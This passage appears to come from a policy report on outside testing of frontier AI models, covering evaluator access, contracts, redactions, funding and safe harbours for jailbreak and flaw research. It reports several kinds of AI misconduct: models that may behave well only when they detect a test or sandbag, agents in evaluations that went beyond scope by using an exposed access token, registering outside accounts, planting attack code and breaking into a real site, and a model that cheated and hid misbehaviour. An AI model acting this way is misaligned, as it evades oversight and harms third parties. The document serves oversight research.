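Real failures are less evenly spread than this example assumes. A model might fail often on one unusual kind of request and never on any other. Testers who know about that kind of request could find the failure in minutes, while others could send 30,000 ordinary queries and see nothing. Testers also have to recognise the dangerous answer among thousands of harmless ones. Information about the model and time to design better tests can help with both problems, which more queries don't solve.

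### Models that recognise tests

A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose the model in the example recognises 90% of the test queries and always behaves well on those. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 queries could then reveal the failure, and the chance of seeing it falls from 95% to about 26%. If the model recognises every test query, no number of queries will reveal the failure.

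Apollo raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception in tests might partly reflect its awareness of being tested. The same doubt applies to Claude Opus 5.5. Neither case shows that a model was hiding dangerous behaviour, but testers cannot rule that out by repeating the same test.

Deeper access gives testers other ways to check. They can fine-tune a model to draw out an ability it may be hiding, or examine its activations for signs of sandbagging. They can also study records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where there are fewer signs of a test. Apollo plans to use such records at OpenAI to look for models' attempts to subvert their developers' intentions. These methods can also fail, but one may catch what another misses.

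### Theft, leaks and tests that escape

Each extra form of access also increases what a thief could steal or a careless tester could leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model files soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Outside testers of closed models rarely hold the files, so a similar leak is less likely. However, researchers have recovered parts of a commercial model through queries alone, and log-probabilities can reveal details of its size and design. Testers who work for several developers may also accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

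Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of different kinds of access after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, and the ratings are expert judgements about partly hypothetical threats. The researchers rated the ability to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, as the most dangerous, because someone could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. They rated ordinary queries among the least dangerous overall, but still "high" risk for finding ways around safeguards.

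Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, include fine-tuning in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Much of this disagreement depends on where the fine-tuning happens. If testers fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, the testers cannot plant a backdoor in the version that customers use. A copy without refusals would still be useful to anyone who stole a tester's password, as would a helpful-only model, which Charnock and colleagues allow at AL1.

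Tests can also cause harm when no thief is involved. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI gave details of the UK AISI evaluation in which models went beyond the permitted scope. The testers had switched off the cybersecurity classifiers and given the agents internet access so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. The task named the simulated networks that the agents could attack, but the testers had not told them what they were allowed to do on the internet. UK AISI identified 19 incidents, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed online and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it put attack code on an internet-accessible server, though there is no evidence that the code affected anyone.

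OpenAI disclosed a second case, at the testing company Irregular. The agents had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The imaginary target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. Irregular paused the evaluations after discovering the error.

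### Safeguards for outside access

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards, divided between developers and evaluators. To prevent theft, developers would keep the model files in secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that let people use data without copying it. Evaluators would screen their staff, store transcripts securely and destroy the data when the evaluation ends. Access would expire automatically, and both sides would check that it had ended, so that nobody could get in through an old account. Evaluators who discovered a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours.

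Developers can also offer deeper access by letting testers request activations or gradients through a controlled interface while the model files stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues favour this approach but acknowledge that some privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large models. Companies would also need staff to run these arrangements, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

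METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, used simpler precautions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers had company escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could still examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Strict physical security can therefore allow fairly deep access, at least for a team of two.

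Some safeguards on outside testing could weaken the tests. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries, which would help a developer notice someone trying to copy the model. But if the logs let the developer read the test questions, it could train its next model to do well on them. Google DeepMind and xAI say they do not log or keep outside testers' inputs and outputs. As a compromise, an independent body could hold the logs and release them only if there were signs of theft or misuse.

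Hurel and colleagues deal mainly with attacks and accidents caused by people, and leave aside harm that begins with the model's own behaviour. The incidents at UK AISI and Irregular, two months after their report, involved both human mistakes and unexpected behaviour by agents. An expiring password would not have prevented either incident. Irregular needed to check that its test environment was sealed, and UK AISI needed clearer rules for the agents' use of the internet.

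In its statement of 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how the company identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test and incident reporting. These are the right topics, but the statement contains no new rules on them.

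Two weeks later, OpenAI announced stricter rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, but these were for its own research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rules include stronger isolation, tighter limits on network access and continuous security testing. OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

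A similar rule for outside tests might have limited the incident at UK AISI. The evaluation began on 25 July, and security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July. UK AISI then contained it within about an hour. But OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which a small nonprofit may not be able to afford. The developer could do the monitoring instead, though it would then see the evaluators' tests.

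## Contracts with evaluators: publication, redaction and payment

A developer that monitors an outside test can see the evaluators' questions, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how the developer may use them. Other contract terms affect how far the public can rely on the result: who chooses what to investigate, whom the evaluators may talk to, who can block or redact the report, who pays, and whether an outsider checks the fix after a bad finding.

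An evaluator's freedom to publish can depend partly on the developer's goodwill. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone after the review. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

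METR still defended the arrangement, arguing that developers can share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and that informal terms let both sides try out methods before they negotiate formal ones. The published report mentioned that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, so OpenAI did allow some criticism. But METR concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, which gave the company little reason to object. Outsiders can't know how OpenAI's lawyers would have responded to the opposite conclusion.

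In 2025, companies often published outside evaluators' findings themselves. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of developers, OpenAI said it reported such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A company that does this decides which findings are relevant and how to word them.

### Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the negotiations that followed were difficult because both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

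Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

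Anthropic cannot suppress METR's conclusions, but it can remove evidence, and a conclusion without its evidence is easier for a company to dispute and harder for readers to trust. A headline on the French technology site Clubic said that the company could not silence its evaluators (Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), which is true only of the conclusions.

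Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR, which is in the highest tier, has similar publication rights to the middle tier but much more access.

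SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in the lowest tier, so the evaluator of one of the most serious risks has the weakest right to publish. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous Risk Report, so requiring approval doesn't always prevent publication. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, but the terms are still at an early stage.

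Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic picks its own evaluators and decides whether they meet them. Experts raised this concern with Reuters about both companies.

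### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed with four evaluators at once and gave each a different subject. METR will examine reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The table compares the evaluators' terms at OpenAI with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may question |
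| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one report | Chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control | Agreed questions, models and periods; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run first; a second assessment under discussion | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Reports to follow |
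| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, documents and staff | Nothing public about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Continuing collaboration | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", without a definition | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

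The Apollo agreement is the easiest to examine because Apollo has described its terms in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the organisation will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's staff will see relevant code and datasets, as well as reinforcement learning records that include the models' reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. They can also query intermediate checkpoints.

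OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to enforce. An embarrassing record may also contain a trade secret, and an evaluator who has never seen the record can't judge why OpenAI withheld it.

Apollo may propose OpenAI employees to interview, but OpenAI decides who can take part. If someone without approval contacts the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo must also send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI.

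Suppose an approved engineer mentions that one of the monitors was off for a week. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It has to confirm the outage independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, and the relevant logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't report that the monitor was off.

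Apollo calls its freedom to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. This freedom is an improvement on OpenAI's terms with METR and Redwood, which reviewed the company's monitoring in July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA, the evaluators could not independently disclose which passages OpenAI had redacted.

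Seven weeks before the announcement, Apollo Research had called for broader access, equivalent to an employee's, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued, as METR had, that testing only the finished model comes too late, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator restricted to agreed questions may have trouble studying procedures that nobody thought to include.

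METR has more freedom within a narrower subject. It can choose what to look for in the selected training run and design its own experiments. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face breach as its example.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

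Altman had said that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, disputes that the agreements provide this. In an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, she said the evaluators have narrow scopes and only two of the four groups really seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked.

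Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that evaluators are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that researchers use. A spokesperson said embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also points out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not yet approved. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, not to Altman's pledge.

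OpenAI gives good reasons for starting with pilots, but they don't show that the company has kept the promise. An employee studying model behaviour can usually ask a colleague an unplanned question, follow up an unexpected result in another team's records and read old discussions. The evaluators can do little of this. METR's access at Anthropic also has exclusions, but Anthropic compares it with the access of its own risk assessors, so readers have a standard to judge it by.

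Some critics want the agreements to go ahead anyway. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, considers them reasonable collaborations if better ones follow. thezvi agrees but notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That omission seems more serious than the lack of Slack access, because a developer could cooperate fully with all four studies and still break a commitment that none of them covers.

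Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. They say the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to, and they see it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for a form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety.

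Mikita Balesni wrote that evaluators were still bargaining over small improvements in access that week. Balesni had asked colleagues why these talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment, and "nobody had a good answer".

These accounts don't directly contradict each other, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule and still be right that evaluators need more access. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what information the researchers shared, with whom, and which rule covered it. Either way, OpenAI employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less. A contract could reduce that fear by protecting staff who answer questions in good faith. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews. These would help if the company also promised not to try to identify who gave an unwelcome answer.

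### METR's access in three investigations

The terms vary a lot even for the same evaluator, as METR's three largest inquiries of 2026 show. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI starting in February, according to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*. The pilot assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The method included a questionnaire, and in June OpenAI gave METR updated answers to key claims from that questionnaire for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

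A questionnaire lets a small organisation put similar questions to several companies and notice when an answer changes. But the companies' staff write the answers, so METR needs other evidence to catch mistakes. The report's 44 documented incidents suggest that the companies disclosed unflattering material, but readers can't tell how many incidents the companies missed or chose to leave out.

The Hugging Face investigation involved direct work on site, but under much tighter limits. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI invited the three investigators three times, for six days in all. Because they needed a new invitation each time, OpenAI could have ended the visits at any point without breaching a contract for continued access.

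The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with less than four at OpenAI. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

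METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Its main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of a public capability index, showed a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

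### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

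According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card because it included models that Anthropic had not released. An outside statistician could recalculate the trend for public models but would have to take the data points for the unreleased ones on trust.

METR's forecast is the claim it trusts least and the one for which the public has the least evidence. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and it has no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

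Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

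McCandlish's argument is plausible for details of training methods. It is a weaker reason to let the company redact anything non-public, since Anthropic alone decided which details would help a rival. An independent body could read the full version and report whether each cut was necessary. McCandlish also says that the study is separate from the work of the embedded evaluators, whose October terms allow only narrow redactions. The heavy cuts therefore don't show how Anthropic will behave under those terms.

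METR's deep access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using figures from the private report that readers of the public version could not see, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

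### After a bad finding

METR has published criticism of a company that gave it access. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected to the small sample in a staff survey, the wording of the questions and other weaknesses in the argument. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later, so this critical review, at least, did not end the relationship.

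An evaluator with the right to publish criticism still can't make a company act on it. After the November study, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. This was her own reading of the study and the policy. McCandlish said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its analysis of where it stood. Anthropic makes the official determination under the policy, so METR can only argue that the determination is wrong.

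Evaluators also need a chance to test fixes. UK AISI found a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI said its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the released version blocked every verified serious attack. That may be right, but the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked in the version customers would use.

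In 2025, OpenAI had given the same institute a strengthened version of its biological safeguards to retest, so both already knew how to arrange a second test. The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring had the same gap as the GPT-5.5 testing. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they published. A contract could reserve a few days for a second test and require the company to disclose publicly any release of the model before that test is complete.

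### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposes comparing such arrangements on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. AAL-2 involves deeper access and covers the organisation as well as its models. AAL-3 involves more sustained scrutiny and relies less on information from the company. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors, and governments could rely on it to enforce a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

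The AAL scale predates the autumn agreements, so this report infers the levels below from the published terms. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1 because METR had limited time and depended on OpenAI for information about incidents. OpenAI's November agreements also mostly fit AAL-1. Apollo's access to internal records and interviews resembles AAL-2, but its list of questions is too narrow to amount to an audit of the organisation.

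METR's October arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 because it covers incidents and company practices. It would reach that level only if six people could check enough of the company. Krell, the security specialist who doubted that they could, told Global Security Mag that the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

No arrangement comes close to AAL-4. An evaluator looking for deliberate concealment would need to confirm that the company had listed every model, that its logs were complete, and that nobody had moved the relevant work to another team. The scale measures what the auditor can know, which may be much more than the public can check. METR's acceleration study combined fairly deep access with heavy redaction, so METR had good grounds for its conclusions, but readers largely had to take its word for them.

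### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided free access and tokens that developers normally charge for. During the acceleration study, METR used Anthropic's free tokens mainly to analyse data. Those tokens were worth little compared with a consulting fee, but companies have also supplied tokens for METR's research and engineering. An evaluator that relies on free access for its other projects could lose it in a dispute with the developer. Under Anthropic's own criteria, dependence on the company is a threat to an evaluator's independence.

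OpenAI pays some evaluators. Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised OpenAI's November 2025 post on outside testing, reports that they receive funding or subsidised computing and that payment never depends on whether the findings are positive. Such a rule prevents OpenAI from directly rewarding favourable findings, but an evaluator who wants another contract next year may still soften a criticism without being asked, as Arthur Andersen had an incentive to do at Enron.

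Goodfire has a different possible conflict of interest. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might sell itself to the developer it assesses should disclose any acquisition talks alongside its findings, as an auditor would disclose an offer from a client.

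Donations let evaluators work without payment from the developer. METR's $71 million in commitments is a large sum for a nonprofit of its kind, but donors can change their priorities, and some may own shares in AI companies. Donors also influence which subjects evaluators study. A donor worried about loss of control may pay for years of work on it while nobody funds tests of a model's effect on elections.

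Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that chooses the assessors. A compulsory levy could work similarly. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million each year, more than METR's commitments. A developer could not punish an evaluator for an unfavorable report by withdrawing its money, because the report would not change what the developer owed.

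The difficulty would move to the people running the fund. If developers held seats on its board, they could still favour lenient evaluators. If a government ran it, ministers might direct money to whichever risk was in the news. A fund also can't make a company open its records, so a securely paid evaluator with poor access would be no better placed than the investigators who had six days at OpenAI.

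More money may not quickly produce more evaluators, since METR has struggled to hire. METR now has staff embedded at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. According to CNA, the developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. A company could ask for a waiting period before someone who has seen its plans works at a competitor, but so few people are qualified that long waiting periods would leave some developers without an evaluator.

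### Standards written by evaluators and by companies

Evaluators and developers have each begun to write rules for outside testing, and their rules cover different things. AEF-1, the form on test conditions that SecureBio filled in for Astra, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. In October, METR proposed broader contract terms, under which developers would allow private interviews and timely publication, and be open about access limits and redactions.

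OpenAI's guidance of 29 May 2026 deals mainly with method. OpenAI asks evaluators to describe the behaviour they tested, the safeguards that were active, their elicitation strategy, the budget, and the harness (the software that gives the model tools and runs the test). It says a standard harness helps when comparing systems under identical conditions, but may make a model look less capable by leaving out a feature the model needs. This is good advice, because a poor harness can ruin a test even when the evaluator is fully independent.

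A test could meet OpenAI's standard for method even if OpenAI had chosen the question, approved every interview and paid for the work. The same applies to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers. Its reporting tiers for biological tests influence what evaluators publish, and developers benefit when those tiers favour secrecy. Evaluators have interests too, since rules that require longer tests and more access bring them more business.

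Readers can benefit before the two sides settle every disagreement. A datasheet's entry on outside testing could state in a few lines who proposed the questions, which staff the evaluators asked to meet but could not, who had the right to block publication, what the company redacted, and who paid. For the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the entry would have needed one more line saying that OpenAI could legally have blocked publication of METR's conclusions.

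## Testing without the developer's invitation

All the evaluators in those agreements work with the developer's permission, and the developer usually has a say in what they test and when. Companies also tend to invite people they know. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers, in informal discussions, had a strong impression that contacts inside OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes. An invited team covers the risks on its list, so a company worried about biological weapons may bring in biologists but nobody who knows how the product answers people with eating disorders. Much invited testing ends around release, before millions of people start using the product in ways its developer did not plan for.

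Uninvited researchers have found serious problems in products already on sale. In 2023, a team outside OpenAI found that GPT-3.5 sometimes disclosed personal information from its training data, including parts of names, phone numbers and email addresses. The team worked with OpenAI to fix the problem before publishing, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a repost of a WIRED article. That case went well, but the researchers had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill.

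### Bans and lawsuits

People who test a model's safeguards have to ask the model for things its developer forbids. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms of service for popular systems prohibited most such research. The terms are meant to stop criminals, but they also apply to someone who plans to report the result.

The most likely penalty is a closed account. The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withheld most details to protect the people involved. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, without warning or explanation while he was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Midjourney gave suspended users no refund and blocked their credit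 cards and email addresses. A university group that loses its account may have to stop its other work on the same model. The researchers found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

Two US laws add to the risk. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who enters a computer system without authorisation or goes beyond what the owner authorised. Lawyers have not settled how the Act applies to a customer who gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden question. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works, including software.

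There is stronger evidence of account bans than of lawsuits. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from ordinary security research. In their closest AI example, the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI alleged that the paper had hacked its product to gather evidence. Still, a graduate student may be unwilling to take even a small chance of being sued by a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

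The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers. It is also limited to security research, so a study of racial bias or bad medical advice might not qualify.

The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201 of US copyright law every three years, and in the 2024 round supporters of AI research asked it to exempt research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress rejected the request that October on the Office's advice. The Office found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' terms of service and control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. The next exemptions are due in October 2027. Until then, the Office's reasoning is a good argument for asking the companies to change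 their rules.

### The two promises of a safe harbour

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for a legal promise and a technical one. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue anyone for good-faith research that followed its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. The promise could not prevent a criminal prosecution, and some images are illegal to generate whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, protections of their own.

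A company could keep the legal promise and still close a researcher's account, so the technical promise would commit it to making all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research and to reinstating accounts it had suspended by mistake. The researchers suggest two ways to do this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company can trace, much as the University of Michigan has served as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Or the company could run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

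In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and stop if they came across someone's private data. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

These promises give researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their safe harbours for security research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues thought the most important condition of the legal promise was that companies give up this discretion. A researcher could then defend their conduct in court, and the company could not settle the matter by withdrawing its protection.

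After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the scope remained somewhat unclear. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, has called for coordinated AI flaw disclosure with a safe harbour. It also offers a standard safe harbour for AI research, but this binds only the companies that adopt it.

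In August 2026, protection was still uncertain for people who find jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards). Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that existing safe harbours may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

### Whether a safe harbour would protect attackers

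The main objection is that a criminal caught asking for weapon instructions could claim to be a researcher. As an objection to the legal promise, this is fairly weak, because the protection depends on what the person did. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it against a real target would have broken the rules and could not claim protection, and criminal law would still apply. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the current rules discourage honest people from studying weaknesses that attackers already exploit.

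The objection is stronger against the technical promise. A court can examine someone's conduct a year later, but by then an attacker may already have used the instructions. An attacker could also report a minor flaw to look respectable and keep a serious one secret. If a company had to finish a review before closing a suspicious account, the attacker would gain time.

An appeals process avoids the last problem because the account can stay closed while reviewers consider the case. Advance approval deals better with the first two because a university can check who someone is and what they plan to do. But it brings back some of the selection that uninvited testing is supposed to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that companies might accept very few partners or exclude critical ones. A reasonable compromise would be to require advance approval only for research that could produce instructions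 for a weapon, and to rely on appeals for everything else.

### What goes into a flaw report

A researcher with legal protection still has to tell the right people about a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 authors, proposes a standard report and a shared body to distribute it. Two of the 34, Longpre and Appel, list the report's main fields in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025): the system, the times, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags to help the company set priorities. If the flaw is a harmful answer, the researcher should also state how often it appears.

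Knowing how often a failure occurs, which a single screenshot can't show, helps people judge whether a repair worked. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 12 of 200 attempts (6%) before a repair and in none of 200 afterwards. If the attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the new rate is about 1.5%.

The 2025 proposal's rules of conduct for researchers resemble those for the safe harbour. Its shared body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, would pass each report to everyone who needs to act on it, much as the CERT Coordination Center can for software flaws. Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that many flaws also affect other systems with similar training data or designs. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. The center would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

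Some of the same researchers have since built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026). To design it, they examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while the companies that receive the reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and users see only the questions relevant to their case.

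Safety datasheets could make these reports easier to judge. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues define a flaw as something that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy, so anyone judging a report needs to know the policy. At the DEF CON security conference in 2024, organisers gave testers detailed model cards that stated the intended behaviour and scope. The testers submitted reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes.

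### One flaw from discovery to repair

The FLARE-AI paper includes a completed sample report on a real flaw. Researchers had found that an ordinary customer could recover confidential details of some OpenAI models, including their internal size.

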